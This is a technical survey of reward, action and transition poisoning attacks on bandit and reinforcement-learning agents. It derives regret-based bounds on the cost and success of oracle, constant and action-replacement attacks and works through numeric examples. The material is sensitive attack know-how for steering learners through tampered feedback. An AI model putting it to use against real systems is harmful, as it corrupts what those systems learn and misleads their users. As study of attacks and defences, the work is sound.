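# Provable guarantees for attacks on reinforcement learning: regret and sample-complexity bounds

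## How an attack on a learning agent is defined and measured

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program tries actions, receives a number called the reward after each one, and gradually shifts towards the actions that earn the most reward. Online shops, news sites and advertisers use such programs to decide what to show visitors, and the reward often comes directly from clicks, purchases and ratings. Anyone who can alter that feedback can alter what the program learns. *Reward Poisoning in Reinforcement Learning* (Rakhsha, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a seller on an e-commerce platform who posts fake purchases and reviews so that the ranking system promotes the seller's product. The ranking program still learns as its designers intended, but from feedback the seller has altered.

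Researchers have proved theorems about how often a learning agent under attack does what the attacker wants, and how much tampering that takes. These theorems require a precise model of the agent, of the attacker and of what counts as success.

### Bandits and Markov decision processes

The simplest model is the multi-armed bandit, in which a learner picks one of K options, called arms, in each of T rounds. In round t it picks arm aₜ and receives a random reward rₜ, whose mean μ(aₜ) it does not know. For the shop, an arm is a product, a round is a visit, and the reward is 1 if the visitor buys and 0 otherwise.

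The learner has to try every arm often enough to know its worth without wasting too many rounds on bad ones. One standard method, ε-greedy, picks the arm with the best average so far, except that with a small probability it picks an arm at random. Another, UCB (for "upper confidence bound"), adds a bonus for uncertainty to each arm's average and picks the highest total. Jun, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits*, designed attacks on both methods. In their version of UCB the total for an arm is

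average reward so far + 3σ √(log t / N),

where N is the number of times the learner has pulled the arm and σ measures the noise in the rewards.

In many tasks an action also changes the state the learner faces next. The usual model is the Markov decision process (MDP), which has S states, A actions, a mean reward R(s, a) for taking action a in state s, and a probability P(s′ | s, a) of moving to state s′ next. In the episodic form, the learner plays many episodes of H steps, returning to a starting state after each one. T counts episodes in some papers and steps in others, so their figures can differ by a factor of H.

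Most of the theory concerns tabular MDPs, which have finitely many states and actions. *When Can You Poison Rewards?* (Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues, 2026) uses the more general linear MDP, in which each state-action pair (s, a) has a known feature vector φ(s, a). The mean reward is the dot product φ(s, a)·θ, where θ is an unknown vector, and the transition probabilities are linear in the same features. A tabular MDP is the special case with a separate feature for every pair.

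A policy π is a rule that assigns an action to each state, and in episodic problems to each step h as well. Its value is the total reward the learner can expect from step h to the end of the episode, starting in state s:

Vₕ^π(s) = E[ rₕ + rₕ₊₁ + … + r_H | sₕ = s ].

The action-value Q is the same total for a learner that first takes action a, whatever π prescribes, and follows π from then on:

Qₕ^π(s, a) = R(s, a) + E[ Vₕ₊₁^π(s′) ],

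where s′ is the random next state. If Q(s, a) is larger than V(s), then switching to a in that state would improve on π. The optimal policy π* leaves no such improvement, and V* and Q* denote its values. For tasks without a fixed end, authors discount the future: a reward τ steps ahead counts only γ^τ as much as one today, with γ between 0 and 1.

The attacker changes the learner's experience so that a target policy, usually written π†, looks optimal. The decision problem the learner then sees is called the poisoned environment, and the margin ε is the amount by which π† beats every other policy in that environment.

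### Regret and sample complexity

Regret is the reward a learner loses, summed over time, by not having followed the best policy from the start. In a bandit whose best arm has mean μ*, and in an MDP where the learner follows policy πₖ in episode k, the formulas are

Regret = Σₜ [ μ* − μ(aₜ) ]  and  Regret = Σₖ [ V₁*(s₁) − V₁^πₖ(s₁) ].

(Dynamic regret, which can be used when the environment changes between episodes, compares the learner with the best policy for each episode.) Suppose visitors to the shop buy the first of two products with probability 0.6 and the second with probability 0.5. Over a million visits, a learner that always shows the second product has a regret of 100,000 sales, while one that shows it only 1,000 times has a regret of 100.

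Theorems on regret describe its growth with T in asymptotic notation. A quantity is O(f(T)) if, for large T, it is at most some constant multiple of f(T), Ω(f(T)) if it is at least some positive constant multiple of f(T), and Θ(f(T)) if it is both. A tilde, as in Õ, means that logarithmic factors are also ignored. A quantity is o(T), or sublinear, if its ratio to T tends to zero. A no-regret learner has o(T) regret, so its average regret per round tends to zero, although its total regret may keep growing.

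Two regret rates are common. Good bandit algorithms such as UCB have regret of order log T on a fixed problem, and the worst-case rate for episodic MDPs is √T. At T = 1,000,000, the natural logarithm is about 14 and the square root is 1,000, while the possible loss is up to 1,000,000 if rewards lie between 0 and 1.

The constants can outweigh these figures, however. Rakhsha and colleagues cite a regret of order √(H²SAT) for the UCBVI algorithm, which matches the known lower bound, and √(H⁴S²AT) for the older UCRL2, where T counts steps. For a small MDP with 10 steps per episode, 20 states and 5 actions, run for a million steps, and with the leading constant set to one, the UCBVI expression comes to 100,000, a tenth of the maximum possible regret. The UCRL2 expression comes to about 4.5 million, which exceeds that maximum, so the bound is vacuous at this T, and so is any attack guarantee that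 rests on it.

Sample complexity is the number of observations a learner needs to reach a stated accuracy with a stated probability. For a learner that acts while it learns, it is usually a count of mistakes. *Unifying PAC and Regret* (Dann, Lattimore and Brunskill, 2017) defines Δₖ as the shortfall of the policy in episode k and N_ε as the number of episodes in which Δₖ exceeds ε. Regret is the sum of the Δₖ, while a PAC ("probably approximately correct") bound limits N_ε. An algorithm is (ε, δ)-PAC if, with probability at least 1 − δ, N_ε stays below a fixed polynomial in S, A, H, 1/ε and log(1/δ), however long the algorithm runs.

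Neither a regret bound nor a PAC bound implies the other. A regret of 1,000 over a million episodes could come from losing a full unit of reward in 1,000 episodes and nothing in the rest, or from losing 0.001 in every episode. Dann and colleagues compare the first case to a drug with rare severe complications and the second to a drug with frequent minor side effects. A PAC learner, meanwhile, may fall short of the best policy by ε/2 in every episode without making a mistake that the PAC bound counts. Many PAC algorithms do roughly this, because they stop learning once they have found a policy within ε of the best. With ε = 0.1, the regret after a million episodes is then 50,000 and still growing linearly.

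Dann and colleagues prove that no algorithm can have both sublinear expected regret for all T and a finite PAC bound for small ε on every two-armed bandit. Sublinear regret requires the learner to keep pulling each arm forever, in case it has misjudged one, and every pull of the worse arm counts as a mistake.

An attacker mainly wants to know how many times the learner will stray from the target. If total regret over a fixed horizon is at most R, then at most R/ε episodes can fall short by more than ε. This bound grows with the horizon T, so it is not a PAC bound, but it is still good enough for an attacker. Rakhsha and colleagues therefore assume that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the learner takes at most SubOpt(T, ε, δ) ε-suboptimal actions in T steps, meaning actions that no policy within ε of the best would take. They require SubOpt to be sublinear in T and note that sublinear regret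 guarantees this.

### What the attacker can change and what the attacker knows

In most of this work, the attacker intercepts the exchange between the learner and its environment. In Jun and colleagues' model, the learner pulls an arm and the environment generates a reward. The attacker sees both and subtracts an amount of her choosing from the reward before it reaches the learner, who doesn't know the attacker exists. Such an attack is possible in large recommender systems because they choose arms, collect rewards and update the policy in separate modules that pass records between them.

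*Understanding the Limits of Poisoning Attacks in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Rangi, Xu and colleagues, 2022) calls this a man-in-the-middle attack and lets the attacker change actions as well as rewards. The learner chooses action a, but the attacker passes a different action a° to the environment, which returns the reward and next state for a°. The learner attributes both to a. *Provably Efficient Black-Box Action Poisoning Attacks Against Reinforcement Learning* (Liu and Lai, 2021) studies attacks on actions alone and gives the example of someone tampering with a self-driving car's braking signal.

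A stronger attacker can change the transition probabilities. Rangi and colleagues observe that this amounts to replacing the learner's action with one that need not be among those available. Other attackers edit a log of past interactions before the learner trains on it. Rakhsha and colleagues consider that problem somewhat easier, since the attacker sees all the data at once and does not have to make decisions as the data arrive. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026), in a survey passage, still groups attacks in much the same way, by whether they target rewards, actions, dynamics or batch data.

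Zeng, He and colleagues (2025) argue in *Practical Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits via Fake Data Injection* that the Alice-and-Bob model misrepresents what real attackers can do. A rival restaurant can't overwrite the ratings that diners submit to a restaurant app. It can register a limited number of fake accounts, and their reviews must stay on the scale of one to five stars. But those accounts can also rate restaurants the app has not just recommended, which Alice cannot do. The objection seems right for recommenders with public reviews, but it has less force where the attacker is inside the data pipeline or where the learner trains on a simulator that someone else controls.

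Attack models also differ in how much the attacker may change each reward. Jun and colleagues put no limit on what Alice may subtract. Rangi and colleagues also treat the case in which the altered reward must stay between 0 and 1, and Zhang (2021), in *Adversarial Learning in Sequential Decisionmaking*, caps each change at a fixed amount Δ. In Zhang's example, a chatbot learns from the mood of its users' replies. A hostile user answers a compliment with anger, so the chatbot records a negative reward.

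A white-box attacker knows the environment, the learner's algorithm, or both. Zhang's attacker also reads the learner's current table of Q-values at every step. A black-box attacker sees only the states, actions and rewards as they occur. Some attackers fall in between, such as Alice, who knows which algorithm Bob runs but not the mean rewards of the arms. Black-box attacks still rely on assumptions. For example, the attacker in Rakhsha and colleagues' work knows nothing of the learners' internals, but the proof requires the learners to be competent, as defined by the SubOpt condition.

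All these attacks happen during learning. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) lists the literature on poisoning separately from the literature on attacks against a finished policy. An attacker of the second kind changes what the policy observes, such as a few pixels of a video-game frame, so that it takes a harmful action. The policy does not change, and the harm ends when the attack ends. Regret-based guarantees do not apply to these attacks, because a finished policy no longer learns and has no regret bound for an attacker to exploit.

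### Attack cost, attack loss and the criterion of success

Liu and Lai separate two quantities. The attack cost is how much the attacker changes, which for them means the number of steps on which the attacker replaces the learner's action. The attack loss is the number of steps on which the learner's own choice departs from the target policy. For attacks on rewards the most common cost is the total size of the changes,

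C = Σ | r − r̂ |,

where r is the true reward, r̂ is the altered one, and the sum runs over all steps.

Liu and Lai describe an attack that shows why both loss and cost must be measured. Whenever the learner picks the optimal action, the attacker replaces it with the target action, and vice versa. The target policy then looks optimal, so a no-regret learner soon follows it almost always, and the loss is sublinear. But the attacker must then intervene almost always, so the cost grows in proportion to T. The attack also does no harm, because the environment keeps receiving optimal actions.

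An attack is therefore usually considered successful if the learner follows the target on T − o(T) rounds and the attack's total cost is o(T). In a two-armed simulation by Jun and colleagues, where the target arm was worse by 0.1, an ε-greedy learner pulled the target 9,994 times in 10,000 rounds under attack and 6 times without it. The limit on cost also explains why these attackers leave the target action alone and make the alternatives look worse. An attacker could raise the target arm's reward instead, but would then have to do so on nearly every round, which would make the cost linear in T.

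Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues call an environment attackable with respect to a target policy if, for any no-regret learner, there exists an attack of cost o(T) that makes the learner follow the target in at least T − o(T) episodes, with high probability and for all sufficiently large T. Because the definition fixes the learner first, the attack may depend on it. The o(T) limit on cost is generous, since it allows a cost of T / log T, which is about 72,000 when T is one million.

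Rangi and colleagues state the goal differently. They require that the target policy have a higher value in the poisoned environment than any policy that departs from it, and they conclude that the learner takes the target action on Ω(T) steps. That bound alone would allow a learner that takes the target action on only a tenth of the steps. In their main attack, however, the attacker replaces every off-target action, and they show that it makes only Õ(√T) replacements. The learner therefore chooses off-target actions on only Õ(√T) steps, which meets the usual criterion.

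Papers also measure the amount of tampering in different ways, and the differences are large enough to change what a theorem means. In the example of the shop with two products, suppose the attacker lowers the recorded reward of the better product by 0.2 whenever the learner shows it, which makes it look worse than the other product. Suppose also that the learner shows it 1,000 times in a million visits.

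| Way of counting the cost | Who uses it | Cost of this attack |
|---|---|---|
| Total size of the changes | Jun and colleagues; Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues | 200 |
| Number of changes | Rangi and colleagues, alongside the total size | 1,000 |
| Average per step, plus a penalty λ for each off-target step | Rakhsha and colleagues | 0.0002 + 0.001λ |
| Largest change prepared for any arm, summed over all rounds | Lykouris and colleagues (2018), as Jun and colleagues describe them | 200,000 |

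Under a bound on the total size of the changes, one change of 200 counts the same as a thousand changes of 0.2, although the single large change would be far easier to spot. A bound on the number of changes does not limit their size. This matters less when altered rewards must stay between 0 and 1, because the total size then cannot exceed the number of changes. Zeng and colleagues require both the number of fake records and the summed distance of the fake rewards from the true means to be o(T).

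The distinction in the last row of the table affects the measured size of an attack. Lykouris and colleagues designed a bandit algorithm that withstands tampering by an attacker who must commit to a change for every arm before the learner chooses. Under this rule, the attacker in the shop adds 0.2 to the total on every visit, including the 999,000 visits on which the learner does not show the better product. An attack that is small by Jun and colleagues' measure can therefore be very large by this one, so a proof that some learner tolerates a corruption budget of C need not contradict a proof that an attack of size C by Jun and colleagues' measure succeeds.

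Average costs need the most care, because the average can be small while the total grows linearly in T. Rakhsha and colleagues let L learners run one after another in the same environment, for T steps each, and show that the average attack cost per step tends to zero as both L and T grow. Rangi and colleagues derive the corresponding total, Õ(T log L + L√T). The first term comes from the early learners, which the attacker uses to find out how the environment works. For any fixed number of learners, that term is linear in T, so the bound is not o(T). With a thousand learners, a million steps each and constants of one, the total is about 7.9 million, or less than 0.01 per step. The theorem suits an attacker who faces many similar learners in sequence, such as a fleet of automated drivers, but doesn't help one with a single victim.

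Papers also define "cost" differently. Zhang uses "attack cost" for the number of rounds on which the learner's Q-table does not yet prefer the target actions, which is close to what Liu and Lai call loss. The changes themselves add nothing to Zhang's attack cost as long as each stays within Δ.

### Certified attacks and certified defences

Certifying an attack means proving a theorem that bounds its cost and its loss under stated assumptions about the environment, the learner and the attacker's powers. The bound usually holds in expectation or with probability at least 1 − δ. In machine learning, "certificate" more often means a proof that a defence holds. Such a proof has to rule out every strategy within the attacker's limits, whereas certifying an attack only requires exhibiting one strategy that works.

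Zhang proves theorems of both kinds for the same learner, one that runs Q-learning, a method that keeps a table of estimated Q-values and corrects one entry after each step. For the defence, let

Δ₁ = (1 − γ)/2 × the smallest gap, over all states, between the Q* of the best action and of the second best.

If the attacker can change each reward by less than Δ₁, then from some point on the learner follows the truly optimal policy with probability 1, whatever the attacker does. Zhang also constructs an attack that makes the learner adopt the target policy on all but finitely many rounds if the attacker can change each reward by more than a second threshold. In an example with a chain of five states, where the target policy has the learner bump against the left-hand wall, the thresholds are 0.0069 and 0.132. Neither theorem establishes whether an attacker who can change each reward by 0.05, which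 is between the two thresholds, could force the target policy.

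## How a learner's regret bound becomes a bound on the attack

Zhang's theorems concern a single algorithm. A more general proof covers every no-regret learner and uses only the learner's regret bound, R(T). A learner with low regret seldom picks an action that is clearly worse than the best one. If an attacker controls which action looks best, R(T) therefore limits how often the learner picks any other action.

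### The proof for bandits

Suppose the attacker knows the mean reward of every arm and wants the learner to pull a target arm that is not the best. The proof has four steps.

1. The attacker designs a poisoned environment in which the target arm's mean reward exceeds that of every other arm by at least ε.
2. The attacker creates this environment only by lowering the rewards of the other arms, and passes on the target arm's rewards unchanged.
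3. The attacker always subtracts the same amount from a given arm, so the learner faces an ordinary bandit problem in which the target is the best arm. Each pull of another arm costs at least ε of regret in that problem. Total regret there is at most R(T), so the learner departs from the target at most R(T)/ε times.
4. The attacker pays only for departures. If no single change is larger than D, the total cost is at most D × R(T)/ε.

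Both bounds are o(T) whenever R(T) is. If the regret bound holds only in expectation, so do the bounds on departures and cost.

Suppose two arms have true means 0.7 and 0.5, and the second is the target. With ε = 0.1, the attacker has to lower the first arm's mean to 0.4 by subtracting 0.3 from its reward on every pull. If the learner's regret bound is R(T) = 2√T, its regret is at most 2,000 at T = 1,000,000. The learner then pulls the first arm at most 2,000 / 0.1 = 20,000 times, so the attacker changes the rewards by at most 20,000 × 0.3 = 6,000 in total, or an average of 0.006 per round.

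The regret in step 3 is measured in the poisoned environment. Under the true means, the learner loses 0.2 on each of at least 980,000 rounds, so its true regret is at least 196,000. The attacker causes this by changing rewards by a total of at most 6,000.

### Choosing the margin

A larger margin makes this attack cheaper. With ε = 0.5, the attacker subtracts 0.7 and brings the first arm's mean down to zero. Each departure now costs the learner 0.5 of regret, so there are at most 4,000 departures and the cost is at most 2,800. The change per departure has slightly more than doubled, but the maximum number of departures has fallen by a factor of five. In general, if the better arm's true mean exceeds the target's by Δ, the cost is at most

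R(T) × (Δ + ε)/ε = R(T) × (1 + Δ/ε).

The attacker must subtract Δ on every departure just to bring the other arm level with the target, and this part of the change does not discourage the learner. With a larger ε, the attacker subtracts Δ less often.

By the formula, a larger ε is better for the attacker, but this has two limits. If rewards must stay between 0 and 1, the attacker cannot push the first arm's mean below zero, so the margin can be at most 0.5 in the example. The learner also has to try each arm a few times however bad it looks, so R(T) cannot stay fixed while ε grows without limit.

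Jun and colleagues allow for this in a calculation for learners such as UCB, which pull an inferior arm about C + (log T)/ε² times, where C is a constant. Each of those pulls adds Δ + ε to the attack cost, so the total falls and then rises as ε grows. With C and the other constants set to one, Δ = 0.2 and T = 1,000,000, the total is about 415 for ε = 0.1, 39 for ε = 0.5, 7.8 for ε = 3.7 and 11.6 for ε = 10. The best margin ε grows roughly as √(log T), so an attacker has to know T in advance to choose it.

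### Why the attacker lowers the alternatives

If the attacker instead raises the target's rewards, the total change to rewards grows linearly with the number of rounds. In the example, the attacker would add 0.3 to the second arm's rewards and leave the first arm's alone. The margin would again be 0.1, so the learner would again depart from the target at most 20,000 times. But the attacker would have to add 0.3 on each of the remaining rounds, of which there are at least 980,000. The total change would be at least 294,000, compared with at most 6,000 for lowering the first arm's rewards.

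### The oracle attack and the constant attack

Jun and colleagues call the attack in the example the oracle attack, because it requires knowledge of the true means that a real attacker almost never has. Whenever the learner pulls an arm i other than the target K, the attacker subtracts

Δᵢ^ε = max(μᵢ − μ_K + ε, 0).

An arm already worse than the target by ε needs no change. They prove that, against a learner with O(log T) regret, the oracle attack makes the learner pull the target T − o(T) times in expectation, at an expected cost of O(Σᵢ Δᵢ^ε log T). They assume logarithmic regret to keep the proof simple, and note that more general statements hold for sublinear regret.

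An attacker who doesn't know the arms' mean rewards could subtract the same amount A from the rewards of every arm except the target. Jun and colleagues prove that this constant attack succeeds if and only if A exceeds the largest gap in mean reward between the target and a better arm. When it succeeds, the expected total amount subtracted is O(A log T).

In the two-armed example the gap is 0.2. Subtracting 0.25 from the first arm's rewards puts the target ahead by 0.05, so the learner pulls the first arm at most 40,000 times and the attacker subtracts at most 10,000 in total. If the attacker subtracts only 0.15, the first arm still looks better, with a mean of 0.55 against 0.5, and the regret bound instead limits the learner to at most 40,000 pulls of the target. The attack then fails, even though the attacker subtracts 0.15 on at least 960,000 rounds, a total of at least 144,000.

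Guessing too high is therefore much safer than guessing too low, although with many arms the attacker changes rewards more than necessary on those that needed only a small change. Jun and colleagues also simulated the constant attack on ε-greedy and UCB learners with a gap of 1. When the attacker subtracted 1.2, both learners pulled the target on nearly every round. To measure the gap instead of guessing it, an attacker has to estimate the means from the learner's own pulls.

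### Extending the proof to Markov decision processes

In an MDP an action also affects later rewards, so the attacker has to compare whole policies. *Policy Teaching via Environment Poisoning* (Rakhsha, Radanovic and colleagues, 2020) extended the proof to learners that act indefinitely, without episodes or discounting, and try to maximise their average reward per step. The average reward of policy π is ρ(π), and the fraction of steps that π spends in state s is μ^π(s). The attacker knows the rewards and transition probabilities but not the learner's algorithm.

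In the poisoned environment, ρ(π†) must exceed ρ(π) by at least ε for every other policy π. With 20 states and 5 actions, there are about 95 trillion policies. Rakhsha and colleagues prove that the attacker need only check the policies that differ from the target policy π† in a single state. There are S(A − 1) of these, or 80 in this example.

To see why, suppose the target beats each of these neighbouring policies by ε, which makes it the unique best policy. If a policy differs from the target in several states, then in at least one of them, switching back to the target's action does not lower the average reward. Repeating this eventually produces a policy that differs from the target in only one state. That policy is at least ε worse than the target, so the original policy is too.

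Let π†{s; a} be the policy that takes action a in state s and otherwise follows the target. The attacker's optimisation problem is to choose new rewards R̂ that minimise the size of the change, ‖R̂ − R‖, subject to two conditions:

- R̂(s, π†(s)) = R(s, π†(s)) for every state s, so that the target's own rewards do not change;
- under R̂, ρ(π†) ≥ ρ(π†{s; a}) + ε for every state s and every off-target action a.

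The solution has a closed form. The attacker lowers the reward of each off-target pair (s, a) by

χ(s, a) = max{ 0, [ρ(π†{s; a}) − ρ(π†) + ε] / μ(s) },

where μ(s) is the fraction of steps that π†{s; a} spends in s. The numerator is the amount by which the attacker must lower that policy's average reward. The policy takes action a only on a fraction μ(s) of its steps, so a cut of χ in the reward lowers the average by only μ(s)χ, and the attacker has to divide by μ(s) to compensate.

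Each condition involves the reward of only one off-target pair, so the attacker cannot make a smaller change at one pair by making a larger one at another. In their 2021 paper, Rakhsha and colleagues point out that the same solution is therefore optimal whether the attacker wants to minimise the largest change, the sum of the changes or some other norm. They write the formula as

χ(s, a) = max{ 0, Q(s, a) − V(s) + ε/μ(s) },

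where Q and V are the values under the target policy. With average rewards, Q and V count only reward above or below the long-run average, since the plain totals would be infinite. A bandit has one state, so μ = 1 and the formula reduces to the oracle attack.

The third step, counting departures, also carries over. In the poisoned environment, an off-target action in state s is worse than the target's action by at least ε/μ(s), and so by at least ε/μ_max, where μ_max is the largest of the visit frequencies μ(s). When the shortfalls are added up over T steps, the V terms of successive states cancel except at the two ends, which contribute at most 2‖V‖, twice the largest absolute value of V. The result is

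expected departures ≤ (μ_max/ε) × (expected regret + 2‖V‖).

Dividing by T gives the theorem's bound on the average mismatch, the fraction of steps on which the learner departs from the target. The total expected cost is at most the number of departures times the largest χ. Since 2‖V‖ does not grow with T, the average mismatch and the average cost both tend to zero for any no-regret learner.

Rakhsha and colleagues tested the attack on UCRL, a no-regret algorithm, in a chain of four states where the target policy always tries to move right. The learner soon followed the target, and the attacker's average cost fell towards zero. They also tested the attack without the first condition, so that the attacker could change the target's rewards as well. This can make the largest change to any reward much smaller. In the two-armed example, the attacker could lower one arm by 0.15 and raise the other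 by 0.15. This version is better against a planner that receives the poisoned rewards once and computes a policy from them, but against UCRL its total cost grew linearly.

### Rarely visited states

The ε/μ term can dominate the others. On average, 1/μ(s) steps pass between visits to s, so the learner visits a state with μ = 0.01 about once every hundred steps. Suppose some off-target action there is worth 0.2 more than the target's action, as in the bandit example, and let ε = 0.1. The attacker has to lower that action's reward by 0.2 + 0.1/0.01 = 10.2. In a state with μ = 0.5, the same advantage requires a change of only 0.2 + 0.1/0.5 = 0.4. If rewards normally lie between 0 and 1, a change of 10.2 is conspicuous, and a limit on the reward range would rule it out.

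The cost bound also becomes much larger. If we ignore the 2‖V‖ term and assume an expected regret of 2,000 and a μ_max of 0.5, the learner departs at most (0.5/0.1) × 2,000 = 10,000 times. The theorem bounds the cost by this number times the largest change in any state, which gives 102,000.

Most of that figure is slack, because the proof counts every departure at the minimum regret, 0.1/0.5 = 0.2. A departure in the rare state adds 0.1/0.01 = 10, so at most 200 can happen there. If no off-target action has an advantage greater than 0.2, the attack cost of each departure is at most twice the learner's regret from it, so the total cost is at most 4,000. This assumes that the learner's regret is still 2,000 when some rewards are as low as −10, which is doubtful.

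Reducing the margin does not solve the problem. With ε = 0.001, the change in the rare state is only 0.3, but the bound on departures rises to (0.5/0.001) × 2,000 = 1,000,000, the total number of steps.

The large change comes from requiring every alternative policy to fall short by the same ε on average. A policy that departs from the target only in the rare state does so on one step in a hundred, so each departure has to lose a lot of reward. The regret proof does not need this requirement. The attacker could instead make every off-target action 0.2 worse than the target action in each state. No change would then have to exceed 0.4, and the bound on departures would still be 10,000.

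The requirement matters more in the 2021 paper, where Rakhsha and colleagues start from a bound on the number of ε-suboptimal actions. With changes of only 0.4, a learner could take the wrong action in the rare state on every visit and lose just 0.002 per step on average. With ε = 0.1, that bound would not count any of these actions as mistakes. With the full changes χ, every departure counts, and the average cost per step is, with probability at least 1 − δ, at most

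(largest χ + λ) × SubOpt(T, ε, δ/L) / T,

where λ is the penalty for each off-target step and L is the number of learners.

All these formulas require μ(s) to be positive, and both papers assume that every policy visits every state with positive frequency. Without this assumption, the target policy could differ from another policy only in states that neither reaches. The two would then be equally good whatever the attacker did, so the target could not beat every alternative by a margin. The assumption is reasonable for cyclical tasks such as managing an inventory, but it fails where one bad move can make some states permanently unreachable.

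### Changing transitions or actions

The reduction also works for an attacker who changes where actions lead. In Rakhsha and colleagues' version, the attacker leaves the target policy's transitions alone and makes other actions more likely to lead to states with low expected future reward. The bound on departures has the same form, but the attacker cannot always construct a suitable poisoned environment. For example, if every action in every state earns the same reward, changing the transitions cannot make one policy better than another. In the four-state chain, an attacker who changed rewards could create any margin up to 1, the largest tested, but one who changed transitions could not create a margin above 0.85.

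An attacker who can only replace the learner's actions has even fewer options. For this case, Liu and Lai designed the α-portion attack, which leaves target actions unchanged. When the learner picks any other action, the attacker replaces it with the worst action with probability α, and with the target action otherwise. The worst action is the one with the lowest Q†(s, a), the action-value under the target policy.

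In the learner's experience, every off-target action in state s is therefore worth

(1 − α) V†(s) + α minₐ Q†(s, a) = V†(s) − α [V†(s) − minₐ Q†(s, a)].

To prove that the target now looks optimal, Liu and Lai work backwards from the last step of the episode. If the target is optimal from step h + 1 onwards, the formula shows that it is optimal at step h too. Let Δmin be the smallest value of the square bracket over all states and steps. Each departure costs the learner at least αΔmin of regret, so

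expected cost ≤ expected loss ≤ R(T) / (αΔmin).

The attacker replaces an action only when the learner departs from the target, so the cost cannot exceed the loss. The bound contains no visit frequency because Δmin measures the harm of a single action in a given state. An attacker who knows the environment should set α = 1, since a smaller α helps only an attacker who still has to estimate the target policy's value.

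This attack fails in the two-armed example because the target is the worse arm. The attacker has no worse arm to substitute for the first, so it can at best make the two look equal. If we add a third arm with mean 0.2, Δmin is 0.3, and a learner with a regret bound of 2,000 departs from the target at most 6,667 times when α = 1.

Liu and Lai therefore require V†(s) > minₐ Q†(s, a) at every state and step, which excludes any target policy that prescribes the worst action in even one state at one step. They describe this condition as ruling out the worst policy, but it rules out many more.

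The main simulation has 10 states, 5 actions and 10 steps per episode, and it draws the target policy at random after excluding the worst action. Without that exclusion, a random policy would meet the condition about once in five billion draws. This is not the chance of a successful attack, because a real attacker would choose the target deliberately. But an attacker who wants to do the greatest possible harm in some state would need the worst action there, which the condition forbids.

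For targets that pass, the simulations agree well with the theorem. Liu and Lai ran the attack with α = 1/H against three no-regret learners (UCB-H, UCB-B and UCBVI-CH) for a billion episodes each. Cost and loss grew as log T and were roughly H/Δmin times the learners' regret without an attack. The theorem's factor, 1/(αΔmin), also equals H/Δmin when α = 1/H.

### What the reduction can and cannot establish

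The proof uses only a regret bound, so the same attack works against any no-regret learner. The attacker need not know which algorithm the victim runs, and the victim gains no protection by switching to another no-regret algorithm. The guarantee is stronger against learners with lower regret bounds, and Rakhsha and colleagues write in the 2021 paper that the learner's efficiency will "backfire". In the two-armed example with ε = 0.1, a learner with a regret bound of T^(2/3), or 10,000, could depart from the target up to 100,000 times, for an attack cost of up to 30,000. Both figures are five times those for the learner with the bound 2√T.

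But that comparison is between upper bounds, so a learner with a larger bound is not necessarily harder to attack. R(T) is often a bound for the worst environment of a given size, and the learner may do far better in the one the attacker builds. In the UCB calculation, the learner pulled the wrong arm about 1,400 times at ε = 0.1, while the bound 2√T allows 20,000. The reduction gives the right order of growth only if the regret bound does, and its constants are rarely tight.

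The attack also ignores the learner's current estimates and makes the same changes in every round. Attacks designed for a particular learner can do better. Jun and colleagues show that, when T is known in advance, an attack designed for UCB can change the rewards by less in total than the oracle attack. Rakhsha and colleagues report in the 2021 paper that an attacker who reads a Q-learner's table can force a target policy exponentially faster than one who makes fixed changes to the rewards.

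If no suitable poisoned environment exists, the reduction yields no attack, but other attacks might still succeed. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues prove the converse for linear MDPs. They compute the best margin by solving a convex optimisation problem and show that if it is negative, the no-regret learner LSVI-UCB resists every attack of cost o(T).

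## Whether the learner's regret bound still holds under attack

The reduction measures regret in the poisoned environment, but the learner's designers proved their bound for a particular class of environments and had no attacker in mind. If the poisoned environment belongs to that class, the bound carries over. If it does not, nothing limits how often the learner departs from the target, even when the target looks best. (Deep reinforcement learners usually have no regret bound at all, so the reduction does not apply to them.)

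### Fixed changes

If the attacker changes the reward in the same way every time the learner takes a given action in a given state, the learner in effect faces an unattacked MDP with different rewards, so any theorem about that MDP also applies under the attack. This remains true if the attacker randomises the change, as long as the probabilities depend only on the current state, action and reward. *Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks* (2025) calls such an attacker non-adaptive, and calls an attacker adaptive if she also uses the learner's past interactions.

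The learner's regret theorem applies under attack only if the altered environment still meets its assumptions. Regret proofs usually assume either that rewards lie between 0 and 1 or that their noise has a known scale σ. The oracle attack of Jun and colleagues subtracts a constant from the reward, which leaves the noise unchanged, so the regret bound still holds for a UCB learner whose bonus depends on σ. Subtracting a random amount would add noise, and a bonus based on the original σ might then be too small.

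Attacks on actions are less likely to break the assumptions behind the learner's regret bound. When Liu and Lai's attack replaces an off-target action, the environment still generates the reward and the next state, so the reward stays in its usual range and a tabular MDP remains tabular.

A linear MDP may not remain linear, however. The learner would see the features of the action it chose alongside the reward of a different action, and there may be no vector θ that fits all these pairs. Attacks on rewards have a similar problem. All the rewards depend on the same θ, so an attacker usually cannot change just one of them and keep the MDP linear. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues let their attacker choose a new vector θ† and compute every altered reward from it. They limit the length of θ† to √d, where d is the number of features, but do not require the altered rewards to stay between 0 and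 1. A tabular MDP with 20 states and 5 actions has d = 100, so this limit alone would permit a reward of −10.

### Rewards outside the assumed range

In the two-armed bandit from before, the arms have means 0.7 and 0.5, and the learner's regret is at most 2√T for rewards between 0 and 1. The attacker wants the learner to pull the second arm, so it records a reward of −10 whenever the learner pulls the first. The regret theorem does not cover rewards outside that range, and what happens next depends on how the software handles them.

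Suppose the software discards the invalid reward. A UCB learner tries untested arms before any others, and the first arm stays untested because the learner never receives a valid reward from it. The learner therefore pulls that arm on nearly all of a million rounds. The attacker changes the rewards by about 10.7 million in total and gets almost no pulls of the target. With unaltered rewards, the same learner discards nothing, so it satisfies its regret bound and counts as a no-regret learner.

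A learner designed for rewards between −10 and 1 would accept the −10. If it shifted and rescaled its rewards to fit between 0 and 1, its regret bound in the original units would be 11 times larger, or 22,000 at T = 1,000,000. When the attacker records −10, each pull of the first arm adds 10.5 to the learner's regret, so the learner makes at most 22,000 / 10.5 ≈ 2,095 such pulls. Recording −10 instead of 0 roughly halves the limit on these pulls, from 4,000 to 2,095, but raises the bound on the attack cost from 2,800 to about 22,400.

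The same correction applies to the rarely visited state in the previous section, where the attack needed rewards as low as −10. The regret bound rises from 2,000 to 22,000, which raises the limit on departures from 10,000 to 110,000.

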